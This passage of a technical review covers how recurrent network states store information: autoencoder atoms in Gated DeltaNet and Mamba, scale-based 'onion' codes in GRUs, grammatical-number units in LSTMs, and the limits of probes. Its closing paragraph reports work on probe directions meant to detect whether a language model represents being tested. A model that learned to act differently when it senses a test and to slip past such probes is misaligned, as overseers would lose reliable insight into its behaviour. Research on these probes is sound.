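| 1 | 1,500 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 1,851 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1,500 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

Overall, the atom did better than deletion at 92.4% of the 4,851 positions. Random atoms usually did worse than deletion, so the improvement depends on which atom is inserted. But an atom can do better than deletion and still leave most of the damage. In layers 1 and 17, the median divergence with the atom was over 70% of the median with deletion.

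The sizes of these divergences also call for caution. The median for layer 9 is 0.40, but Young reports medians of only 0.0004 to 0.0007 for individual atoms of the type that accounts for most of the layer's positions. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the order of the three conditions is safer evidence than the sizes.

The atom F87 shows how misleading the test can be. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.01 with the writes it replaces, yet at its small natural size it did better than deletion at 93.3% of positions. When Young enlarged it to the size of the model's own write, it caused 13 times the divergence of deletion. Atoms that resembled the model's writes did less damage than deletion at that size. Passing the test at natural size therefore doesn't show that an atom matches the write. Across 87 atoms, similarity to the write barely predicted how often the atom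 did better than deletion.

### Where the replacement test fails

The same method failed on a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, where atoms were better than deletion at only 48% of 600 positions, about what chance would give. Yet that model's autoencoder rebuilt the states more accurately than the smaller model's did. Young explains that training rewards rebuilding the whole accumulated state, while the test requires matching a single write. Accurate reconstruction therefore doesn't by itself show that an autoencoder has found the units of memory a model uses.

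Atoms that resemble a model's writes are not necessarily better than deletion. In DeltaNet without a decay gate, a few atoms matched the writes almost perfectly, with a median cosine similarity of 0.997, but atoms were better than deletion only 48.3% of the time. Without decay, earlier writes accumulate in the state, and Young suggests that the atoms captured their average direction instead of the current write. In Mamba-2, atoms resembled the writes much less but were better than deletion at 88.1% of 2,500 positions. For RWKV-7, the rate was 45.3%.

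Young argues that atoms work best when they have the same rank as the model's updates. The evidence for this is mixed. Rank-2 atoms gave only a small improvement in Gated DeltaNet, as expected for a model with rank-1 writes. But taking the largest rank-1 part of an ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction worked just as well there (91.36% compared with 91.25%). Young also classes Mamba-2's updates as diagonal, whereas *OSDN* writes them as outer products. If *OSDN*'s form is right for these states, rank can't explain why Mamba-2's atoms resemble its writes less than Gated DeltaNet's do.

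### Whether a coefficient measures salience

A feature's coefficient is a better guide than a unit's value to which features are present, because it can combine evidence from many units and separate features that share them. It is less clearly a better way to rank those features. Young's formula for Gated DeltaNet shows why. If an atom has coefficient $a_i$, its approximate effect on the score of a token at a later step $t$ is

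$$\Delta \ell \approx a_i \; G \; (w_i \cdot q_t)\,(u_i \cdot r)$$

where $G$ is the share that survives the decay gates and $r$ contains the readout weights for that token. The coefficient is only one of four factors. An atom with a coefficient of 0.8 has a small effect if half of it survives and the later query barely matches it, at 0.1. The product of those three factors is 0.04. An atom with a coefficient of 0.2 gives 0.144 if 90% survives and the match is 0.8. If both suit the token equally well, the atom with the smaller coefficient has 3.6 times the effect.

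Young reports that the formula fits the measured effects with a median $R^2$ of 0.98. Young claims in the main text to have fitted no parameters, but describes in the appendix fitting a scale factor for each combination of prompt, atom and token. In a separate test of 2,000 edits, the formula predicted the direction of the effect correctly 84.6% of the time, but the correlation between predicted and measured sizes was only 0.16. On Mamba-2 and the larger Qwen model, its predictions were worse than using the average effect. The four factors are still a useful list of what a coefficient leaves out.

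Increasing the size of an edit doesn't reliably increase its effect either. Young used the formula to choose directions that should make particular words more likely, then wrote them into the state at three consecutive positions. The chosen word appeared in 8.3% of continuations without the edit, 25% when the edit was three times the size of the model's own writes, and 16.7% when it was six times the size. The same edits had no effect on Mamba-2.

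A coefficient also depends on the autoencoder. When Young repeated the training with different random seeds, fewer than 1% of the atoms had a close match in another run, although the numbers of each broad type stayed similar. The top-ranked atom may therefore have no counterpart in another run, whereas a top-ranked unit is part of the network itself.

The number of features in the dictionary also matters, as *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, September 2026) illustrates. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to compare Mamba-130m, a recurrent language model, with the transformer Pythia-70m. They took the activations from the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer, not from Mamba's recurrent state. For each Mamba feature, they looked for the Pythia feature that was active on the most similar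 set of tokens in 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, measuring similarity by intersection over union.

Nagaraj and colleagues classed 99.98% of the Mamba features as aligned with a Pythia feature, which required an overlap above 0.35. But the highest overlap was only 0.41. If two features are active equally often, an overlap of 0.35 means they share about half their tokens. Two unrelated features that were each active on 55% of all tokens would reach 0.38 by chance. Comparing randomly chosen pairs would show how much of the alignment exceeds chance, but they leave that for future work. They also counted a feature as active whenever its coefficient was above zero, so their result provides no evidence that the two models agree on how strong a feature is.

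The Mamba dictionary had 12,288 features and the Pythia dictionary had 32,768. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that this gives each Mamba feature more chances of finding a match, which may inflate the alignment. The smaller Mamba dictionary may also force unrelated patterns into the same feature. One Mamba feature responded to slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in a Spanish film title, while its closest Pythia match responded only to line breaks after times in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's limited memory may cause this mixing, but a larger Mamba dictionary might have split the feature into several. Until someone trains dictionaries of equal size, a high coefficient for the feature could indicate a web address, a school or a film, much like the value of a polysemantic unit.

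## When scale carries the content

In some recurrent networks, a small activation shows when something occurred, although small activations usually suggest that a feature is weak or absent. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRUs to read a random sequence of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 possible symbols, and then repeat it. While repeating, the network received each of its outputs as its next input, and all other information about the sequence had to come from the hidden state at the end of reading.

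Networks with 128 or more units repeated nearly every sequence correctly, and the smallest, with 48 units, repeated 95% correctly. The smallest networks appeared to store each token at a scale that depended on its position. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network reads it by peeling off one layer at a time.

### A memory with two units

Let token a be the vector (1, 0) and token b the vector (0, 1), and let the three positions have scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence a, b, a then gives the state

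$$1\,(1,0) + 0.1\,(0,1) + 0.01\,(1,0) = (1.01,\ 0.10)$$

A decoder that knows the scales can recover the sequence:

1. Unit 1 has the largest value, so the first token is a. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0.10).
2. Unit 2 now has the largest value, so the second token is b. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0).
3. Unit 1 has the largest value again, so the third token is a.

In the original state, the value of 0.10 means that b came second, not that the network holds b weakly. Sorting by magnitude would misleadingly make b look one-tenth as salient as a. Standardising the units doesn't fix this. Over the eight possible sequences, unit 2 has a mean of 0.555 and a standard deviation of 0.50, so its standardised score here is −0.9, which looks like evidence that b is missing.

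Ablation shows that the small value matters as much as the large one. The same decoder outputs a, a, b when unit 2 is set to zero and b, a, a when unit 1 is set to zero. Each output has two wrong tokens.

Size still matters in this code because larger layers withstand more noise. Adding 0.02 to unit 2 leaves the first two tokens intact but changes the third from a to b. A large value is therefore more robust and can reasonably be called "strongly represented", but its size doesn't make the token more important to the task.

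The decoder has to recover the tokens in order because the first and last lie along the same direction. The final a contributes only 0.01 to a value of 1.01, and the decoder can't detect it until it has removed the first a. The scales also have to shrink fast enough that the earliest remaining token outweighs all the later ones combined. If each scale is $\gamma$ times the one before, the later scales add up to at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the current one, which is below 1 only if $\gamma$ is below 0.5. With $\gamma=0.6$, the sequence a, b, b, b would give a value of 1 for a and 1.176 for b, so the decoder would start with the wrong token.

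Csordás and colleagues built a similar model with $\gamma=0.4$ and trained only its token vectors and readout. All five training runs reached perfect accuracy. The model sets its scale to −1 at the start of the repeat phase, then shrinks it by the same factor as before. Each output fed back as an input therefore cancels its own layer.

### How closing gates produce the scales

A GRU can produce these scales with its update gate. Let $w_t$ be the share of the new candidate $u_t$ in the state, which is $1-z_t$ in the notation used earlier for the GRU. If the state starts at zero, the final state after $L$ tokens is

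$$h_L = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \Big[\, w_j \prod_{k=j+1}^{L} (1-w_k) \Big]\, u_j$$

with all products taken unit by unit. The factor in brackets is the scale of token $j$. It depends on how far the gate was open when the token arrived and how much the later tokens overwrote.

If the gate stays at 0.5 for three tokens, their scales are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. The newest token is the largest, which is the wrong order for repeating the sequence from the beginning. If the gate closes from 0.8 to 0.2 to 0.05, the scales are 0.61, 0.19 and 0.05, and the first token is the largest. If the gate is $w$ at one token, it has to be below $w/(1+w)$ at the next for the older token to stay larger. After a gate of 0.8, for example, the next has to be below 0.44.

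In the 64-unit network, Csordás and colleagues saw all the gates close gradually and together. In the 1,024-unit network, individual gates closed sharply at different positions, so different groups of units froze different tokens. A small value in one of those frozen units may be part of the pattern for a particular token, so magnitude is a doubtful measure of salience in the larger network too.

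### Three explanations and their tests

Csordás and colleagues first expected each position to have its own subspace, a set of directions that no other position uses. To look for these subspaces, they learned a rotation of the hidden state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position. They then copied the coordinates for some positions from one sequence's state into another's. For example, copying positions 1 and 3 from "b 4 a 1" into "X d Y c" should make the network output "b d a c".

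The next hypothesis was that the network stores pairs of neighbouring tokens. A network that receives its own output as input could use these pairs to look up the token it has just produced and output the one that follows. If so, changing a single token usually means replacing two pairs.

The onion explanation came last, after they had seen the gates closing. To test it, they learned a vector $e$ for every token and changed the token at position $j$ by adding a scaled difference to the state:

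$$h' = h + s_j \circ (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g \circ \gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b$$

Here $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are learned vectors with one number per unit. An edit succeeded if the unchanged GRU then produced the intended sequence. The success rates, averaged over five training runs, were:

| Units | Separate position subspaces | Token pairs | Scaled tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
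| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The tests weren't equally hard, because the one for position subspaces replaced about half the tokens at once, while the other two replaced one at a time. The fairest comparison for the 64-unit network is therefore between token pairs, at 1%, and scaled tokens, at 87%. As a control, Csordás and colleagues fixed both $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, so that the scale could only grow by the same amount at each position. Accuracy fell to 21%, so adding the right token difference isn't enough if the scale is wrong.

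A successful scaled edit doesn't prove that a network relies on scale. The edit reaches 94% in the 1,024-unit network, which separate subspaces explain perfectly well. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the formula can imitate sharply closing gates by combining units with different rates of decay. The case for scale coding in the smallest networks therefore depends on the other two explanations failing as well as this one succeeding.

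The same flexibility weakens the claim that a token keeps its direction at every position. If a token's vector is (1, 1) and the two units have decay factors of 0.5 and 0.1, its contribution is (0.5, 0.1) at position 1 and (0.25, 0.01) at position 2, which points closer to the first unit's axis. The 87% is good evidence that position changes the scale of each unit, but it doesn't rule out a change in the token's direction.

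### Why ordinary probes fail

The two-unit memory shows why a linear probe has trouble with this code. The two values always add up to 1.11, so unit 1 alone determines the sequence. As its value rises, the second token changes back and forth:

| Value of unit 1 | Second token |
|---|---|
| 0 or 0.01 | b |
| 0.10 or 0.11 | a |
| 1.00 or 1.01 | b |
| 1.10 or 1.11 | a |

A linear probe can draw only one boundary between a and b here, so it gets the second token right in at most six of the eight sequences and the third token right in at most five.

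Csordás and colleagues trained several decoders on the final states of their 64-unit networks. A linear probe recovered 1% of the sequences, and a non-linear probe that predicted all the tokens at once recovered 4%. A new GRU recovered 25% without access to its own outputs and 98% with it. A probe designed to subtract one scaled token at a time reached 97%.

Their conclusion that an onion representation is impossible to decode without this feedback is too strong, since 25% is well above zero, and a large enough non-linear function could in principle decode any code that gives each sequence a different state. But the results show that a failed probe, even a non-linear one, is poor evidence that a state lacks the information.

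Csordás and colleagues explain the onion code as a way of saving space. Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations (they put the number at 300), which is a lot of directions to distinguish with 64 units. If the network uses scale to mark position, it needs only 30 directions. But 64-unit networks trained without feedback also solved the task. In these networks, edits to token pairs succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 41% for edits to scaled tokens, and a linear probe recovered 89% of the sequences. A shortage of units therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the onion code seems to depend on feedback as well.

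### Scale and rotation in an LSTM that repeats words

In an October 2026 study, *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues tested the idea on more natural sequences. They used a 128-unit LSTM that receives English words as phonemes, or speech sounds, and repeats them. They measured how much the network's combined hidden and cell state changed at each phoneme. The change shrank as the word went on. It stayed flat in untrained networks, so the shrinking comes from training rather than the LSTM design.

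The direction of the change didn't stay the same, however. The changes for one phoneme were similar at neighbouring positions but close to perpendicular at distant ones. Momeni and colleagues therefore proposed a spiral, in which the phoneme's vector rotates by a fixed angle per position while it shrinks. They compared the explanations by replacing one phoneme in the stored word:

| Edit | Result is an invented word | Result is a real word |
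|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0% | 10.2% |
| Subspaces covering two positions each | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| Csordás and colleagues' scaling formula | 63.1% | 90.1% |
| Shrinking and rotation | 72.3% | 92.7% |

Both scaling methods did far better than the subspaces, which is good evidence for the main idea in a different kind of network. The evidence for rotation is less clear. Adding rotation to a purely shrinking scale raised accuracy from 64% to 72%, but adding it to Csordás and colleagues' formula lowered accuracy from 65% to 62%. When the original and edited words were both real, the two scaling methods scored 99.4% and 99.6%. Changing the starting vectors for the phonemes raised the spiral's accuracy from 72.0% to 80.7%, about as large an effect as adding rotation.

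Momeni and colleagues argue that rotation's benefit can't come from the surrounding phonemes, because the edit doesn't receive them. But a phoneme's typical surroundings depend on its position in the word, so the rotation could still capture their average effect. A scale that changed linearly with position did as well as the full formula (65.8% versus 65.0%), which makes the exponential part of the formula look less essential.

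Some failures are due more to the sound patterns of English than to the code. When Momeni and colleagues excluded edits that created three-phoneme sequences absent from the training words, the spiral's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 86.6%. Apparently, a correct change to the state can fail because the decoder never had to produce the resulting sequence in training.

Changing only the cell state worked almost as well as changing both states (88.8% versus 89.9%), while changing only the hidden state never worked. The final hidden state may still contain the information, but the decoder continues from the cell state, which that edit left unchanged.

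A similar idea in the psychology of memory is the primacy gradient, in which earlier items in a list are stronger. Momeni and colleagues looked for a version of it in recordings from 59 electrodes in the auditory cortex of nine people listening to short sentences. The change in activity from one phoneme to the next tended to be smaller later in a word (rank correlation −0.38). Later phonemes are also easier to predict, but the decline appeared at every level of predictability. They caution that this doesn't show that the brain uses the size of these changes to work out position, and they couldn't test for rotation.

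### Whether features are always directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent features as directions. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak version, in which some features are directions, from a strong version, in which all are. Csordás and colleagues accept the weak version, which results from their larger networks support, and offer the onion code as a counterexample to the strong one.

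*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) had already challenged a different part of the hypothesis by arguing that some features need more than one dimension. Linear methods can still isolate such a feature if it has its own subspace, but they can't separate the positions in an onion code, because those positions share their directions. Chris Olah considers a failure of linearity the more serious problem. He wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2024 that it would be "back to the drawing board" if representations weren't mathematically linear.

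Whether the onion code is non-linear depends on whether "linear" describes how the network writes a state or how someone reads it. The two-unit state is just a sum of token vectors, each multiplied by a number. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, study a broader family of sums called tensor product representations, in which each item has a vector $f_i$ and its position has a vector $r_i$:

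$$h = W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i\, r_i^\top\Big) + b$$

The operation vec lists the entries of a matrix as one long vector. If each position's vector is a single number (1, 0.1 or 0.01), this sum gives the two-unit memory exactly. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* explains that a linear calculation can recover every item exactly if the position vectors are linearly independent. Three single numbers can't be linearly independent, because each is a multiple of the others. The onion state is therefore built linearly, but recovering all its items requires a nonlinear calculation.

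Zhang and McCoy say their framework can capture structures like the one Csordás and colleagues found. They fitted it to simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs with 256 units that copied or reversed sequences of six tokens. When they replaced the real final states with the fitted ones, the decoders produced the correct output 99.97% of the time on average, even though linear probes did worse on some positions in the GRUs and LSTMs. So a sum can describe states that linear probes can't fully read. But they didn't test for scale coding, and they used larger networks and an easier task than the ones where Csordás and colleagues found onion codes to be the only solution. I think they're right that the onion code fits their framework, but that doesn't justify looking for one direction per feature.

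Giving up on linear methods has its own risks. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) cite the onion result as evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly. They also prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible non-linear map can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, their maps perfectly matched randomly initialised language models to an algorithm for a task the models couldn't do. A successful intervention therefore means little unless the researcher limits the form of the map in advance.

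The onion edit holds up fairly well against this objection. For a 64-unit network, it uses 30 token vectors and four scaling vectors, a total of 2,176 learned numbers that must work for every sequence. It also failed in the control with a restricted scale, where an all-purpose map would not be expected to fail.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder based on matching pursuit, an algorithm that finds the best-matching feature, subtracts it and repeats the search on what remains. In its usual form, matching pursuit would remove the whole 1.01 from unit 1 in the first step, along with the last a. To recover both copies of a, the method would also need the scale of each position.

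### Limits and larger models

Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that they found networks that depended on onion codes only among small GRUs trained on one artificial task. The code suits a network that recalls a sequence forwards or backwards, but not one that must retrieve the fifth item without going through the first four. They suspect that other gated networks, state-space models and transformers could also learn onion codes, since large language models also represent far more features than they have dimensions, but they didn't test this.

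Numerical precision also limits the number of layers. With a factor of 0.4, the ninth token has a scale of about 0.0007. In bf16, a 16-bit number format, values just above 1 are 0.0078 apart, so adding 0.0007 to 1 changes nothing. The GRUs still learned onion codes easily in bf16, perhaps because many units held redundant copies. Nobody has measured how much such a code can hold.

Recent work on state-space models such as Mamba shows that recurrent states retain earlier content but doesn't settle how they store it. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) reconstructs text from Mamba's final state with a decoder that produces one token at a time. Such a decoder could succeed either by peeling off layers of different magnitude or by reading separate directions.

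*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) follows the concept "Seattle" through a prompt that mentions the Space Needle but never the city. In one layer of Mamba-2, a readout of the recurrent state ranked Seattle first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, Seattle was outside the top 100 during the later words "its northern border". The concept might keep ranking first in the recurrent state because it has the largest scale or because it has a direction of its own. One way to test this would be to rescale a stored item to the size typical of another position and check whether the model then treats it as having come earlier or later.

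## What a large value shows about abstract features

A unit can have a large value because the network has just read a particular word, because a line of text has just begun, or because the sequence is long. This information may be useful to the network, but it isn't abstract. An abstract encoding tracks a property across different surface forms, and the network uses the encoding as information about that property.

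Grammatical number is a good test case because the rule is simple but the surface cues can mislead. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. If a unit has a large value just after "keys", it might be tracking a plural subject, but the value would fit equally well if the unit were tracking the word "keys", nouns that end in "s", the second word of a sentence or the most recent noun.

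### From a large value to an abstract feature

It takes four steps to conclude that a unit encodes plural subjects:

1. The unit is large when the subject is plural.
2. It isn't large when only the surface cues are present, such as a plural noun that isn't the subject.
3. The first two steps still hold with new words and in new constructions.
4. The network uses the value as the number of the subject.

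A large value in one hidden state supports only the first step, and only for one sentence. For the second step, researchers need sentences that separate the property from its cues, such as "The key to the cabinets". For the third, they have to test constructions that they didn't use to choose the unit. For the fourth, they have to show that changing the value turns "are" into "is" and leaves other predictions mostly unchanged. The successful edits to the Sokoban network's path channels are this kind of evidence, while the sentiment unit's high accuracy on film reviews mainly supports the first step.

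### Two units that carry number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, tested most of these steps on a single network, an English language model that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia in 2018. The model has two layers of 650 LSTM units and had no special training in agreement. Lakretz and colleagues gave it the beginnings of sentences and counted an answer as correct if the model assigned a higher probability to the right form of the verb than to the wrong one.

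They didn't look for large values. They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and repeated the tests, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. Two units in the second layer, 776 and 988, had an exceptional effect. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and a dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10%:

| Beginning of the sentence | Subject | Second noun | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
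|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boy | singular | none | 100 | – | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately | singular | none | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
| The boys openly and deliberately | plural | none | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| The boy near the car | singular | singular | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars | singular | plural | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car | plural | singular | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
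| The boys near the cars | plural | plural | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |

Removing unit 988 lowers accuracy only for singular subjects, and removing unit 776 lowers it only for plural ones. When the two nouns differ in number, accuracy falls to near chance. This is good evidence for the fourth step, because the drop depends on the property in the label. Part of the pattern may come from the method, though, since setting unit 988 to zero changes little if it is already near zero when the subject is plural.

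The network was less accurate on "The boys near Pat", at 68.9%. Removing unit 776 lowered this to 39.9%, so the remaining units seem biased towards the number of the nearest name.

### How the gates protect the number

Lakretz and colleagues averaged the gate values over many sentences to see how the units retain the subject's number across intervening nouns. At a singular subject, the input gate of unit 988 opens and its forget gate falls, so the new number replaces the old content. The forget gate then stays near 1 and the input gate near 0 until the verb, which stops the plural "cars" from overwriting the singular "boy". Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects. The input gate stays slightly open for one word after the subject, and Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun determines the number.

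Both units store grammatical number as a negative value. The cell value of unit 988 is below −1 just before the verb, so its hidden value is negative. Its weights to singular verb forms are also negative, so the unit raises their scores. If its hidden value is −0.7 and its weights are −0.5 to "greets" and 0.5 to "greet", it adds 0.35 to the score of "greets" and subtracts 0.35 from the score of "greet". LSTMVis would miss this unit because its threshold is positive.

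Chien and colleagues measured timescales of about three words for these two units. That seems too short for the task, but their method measured how quickly, on average, earlier text stopped affecting a unit. A unit that resets at each new subject can lose its earlier content quickly and may still hold a value for much longer until the verb appears.

The gates have to open and close at the right words, so the network needs some information about sentence structure. To look for it, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear regression to predict how many phrases were still open at each word. This number normally rises with the word's position, so they sampled words for which the two were unrelated. Otherwise, a unit that only counted words might have looked like a syntax unit. The regression explained 85% of the variance and gave unusually large weights to a small group of units.

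In one of these, unit 1150, the cell value rises between the subject and its verb and drops sharply afterwards, even when another verb comes between them. Unit 1150 also has exceptionally strong weights to the gates of both number units, positive to the forget gates and negative to the input gates. While its value is positive, it pushes the number units to retain their stored values and block new input. The number units also suppress each other. Their values are negative and the weights between them are positive, so each tends to close the other's gates.

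The evidence that unit 1150 controls the number units is weaker than the evidence for the number units. Removing the syntax units as a group lowered accuracy more than removing random groups of the same size in most of the tests with an intervening noun, but removing unit 1150 alone had no effect comparable to removing either number unit. Its weights and timing make it a plausible controller. Changing its value halfway through a sentence would test this directly.

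### Units that follow the last noun

In sentences as short as "The boy greets", the network still made the verb agree with its subject after losing any single unit, so it must also store number outside its two number units. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the subject's number from the states of all the other cells, recorded at the subject. They then tested the probe on later words in sentences whose two nouns differed in number. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for predictions that are always the wrong way round.

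The probe worked fairly well up to the word before the second noun. Its AUC then fell to zero, which means that the remaining cells had switched to the second noun's number. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten short-range units that do this. Removing all ten hurt performance on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten.

Immediately after "The boy", a short-range unit and unit 988 may both have large values. That hidden state doesn't show which of them will still indicate a singular subject after "near the cars". The short-range unit won't, however large its value was after "The boy".

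A correct value in a long-range unit doesn't guarantee a correct verb. Lakretz and colleagues noticed that the long-range units, 776 and 988, almost always indicated the right number even when the network chose the wrong verb. They suggest that the short-range units interfered, but they didn't measure how often this happened.

### Two subjects waiting for their verbs

A network with so few long-range units should have trouble storing two grammatical numbers at once. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested this in Italian in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. They first checked whether the number units were specific to one English network by ablating units in 20 Italian LSTMs of the same design, starting with the most important. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, removing two units reduced average accuracy to chance.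 Removing more reduced it to about 10%, so the networks apparently default to the singular when they lose the stored number. Gender showed a similar pattern, with accuracy close to chance after three units were removed.

In 19 of the 20 networks, the most important unit carried grammatical number across the intervening noun. Seven of these networks encoded singular and plural as opposite signs in a single unit instead of using separate units. For example, unit 815 in Gulordava and colleagues' Italian model is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones.

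The harder sentences had one subject-verb pair nested inside another, as in "The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids…". The network reads "son" first and stores its grammatical number until "avoids". It also needs the number of "girl" for "loves". Lakretz and colleagues predicted that the network would get the outer verb, "avoids", right and the inner verb, "loves", wrong, although the outer verb is further from its subject.

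The results matched the prediction. The Italian network made almost no errors when the first subject's verb came before the second subject. In nested sentences, it did much better than chance on the outer verb. On the inner verb, it did worse than chance when the two subjects differed in number and a noun phrase separated the inner subject from its verb, usually choosing the form that agreed with the outer subject. When the inner verb came straight after its subject, the network still made many errors but did better than chance, probably because the short-range units could help.

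Unit 815 held the right number for the outer subject throughout, so it is accurately labeled "number of the main subject" rather than "number of the next verb's subject". But the network also applied the stored number to the inner verb, so it doesn't use the value only for the main subject's verb.

Lakretz and colleagues also tested 61 Italian-speaking students, who read similar sentences one word at a time and reported any violations. Like the network, the students made more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one when the subjects differed in number. But lengthening the inner dependency didn't significantly increase this effect, contrary to the prediction, and the students stayed just above chance on the hardest inner verbs. The comparison is approximate because the students had to notice wrong verbs, while the network chose between two forms. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that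 people may manage two such dependencies but fail at three, though this experiment didn't test that.

### What probes add

Unlike single-unit ablations, probes can find features spread across many units. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) had already trained probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, on the same English LSTM to predict whether the main verb would be singular or plural. The probe on the second layer's cell state was right 91% of the time in sentences where the LSTM chose the correct verb, but only 65% of the time where the LSTM chose the wrong one.

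Giulianelli and colleagues trained a separate probe for each step from the subject to the verb and tested each one on all the other steps. Probes trained on the words in between worked well on each other's steps, but probes trained at the subject or the verb transferred poorly. The network therefore represents grammatical number differently at the subject than at the words between the subject and the verb. In sentences that the LSTM got wrong, the problem was already visible at the subject, before the misleading noun appeared.

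They also used the probes to intervene. After the LSTM had read the subject, they moved its hidden and cell values slightly in the direction that would correct the probe's prediction, then let it continue. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on natural sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on grammatical nonsense sentences. The edits used the correct answer, so the LSTM didn't become better at finding the subject by itself. But the results are good evidence that the values the probe used also affect the LSTM's choice of verb.

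A probe can recover information that the network doesn't use, so an intervention is needed to test whether the network uses it. In *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018), an LSTM learned to restore missing suffixes in Basque. Probes could recover much of the grammatical information needed for the right suffix even when the LSTM predicted the wrong one.

### A probe can learn the task itself

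Suppose a hidden state identifies the current word but doesn't group plural nouns together. A powerful probe could memorise which words are plural and still score highly. Its score would mostly reflect what the probe learned from its labelled examples.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this problem. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, with 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them, so high accuracy on the control task shows that the probe is good at memorising. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

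They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe scored only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task, but it was far better at memorising random tags. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe scored slightly lower, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4.

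Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in a control task, so the ideal probe for the control task simply memorises each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random tags. Its own method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the length of the shortest description of the labels, given the hidden states. This measure also counts the effort the probe needs, and researchers don't have to tune the probe by hand to make it selective.

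Even a highly selective probe leaves the fourth step untested.

### Labels that change with the text

In Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues' *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), coordinate 221 of BERT's final layer received three incompatible labels. Among Quora questions, its highest activations came from questions about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they came from sentences that began with a date, and in novels, from passages about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

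Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish global concepts, which have the same direction everywhere, from dataset-level concepts, which have a consistent direction in only one kind of text. To look for both, they checked whether words became steadily more or less common as a coordinate's value rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of word-coordinate pairs within a single dataset. But only about 6% of pairs changed in the same direction in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia datasets, compared with about 3% expected by chance if the two datasets were unrelated. Some meanings therefore carry over between texts, but most of the patterns found within a single dataset did not.

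Which number units ablation identifies in the LSTM also depends partly on the test set. On natural sentences collected by Linzen and colleagues, removing the plural unit lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%. Removing the singular unit had no comparable effect, so ablation on this dataset alone would have missed it.

More abstract features are even harder to separate from the texts researchers use to find them. To measure whether a language model represents that someone is testing it, researchers often average its activations on prompts that announce a test and subtract the average on ordinary prompts. They then score the model by how well the resulting direction separates new examples. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, kept the tasks identical and combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of describing ordinary use. Directions from the same wording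 but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with only 0.37 for directions from different wordings.

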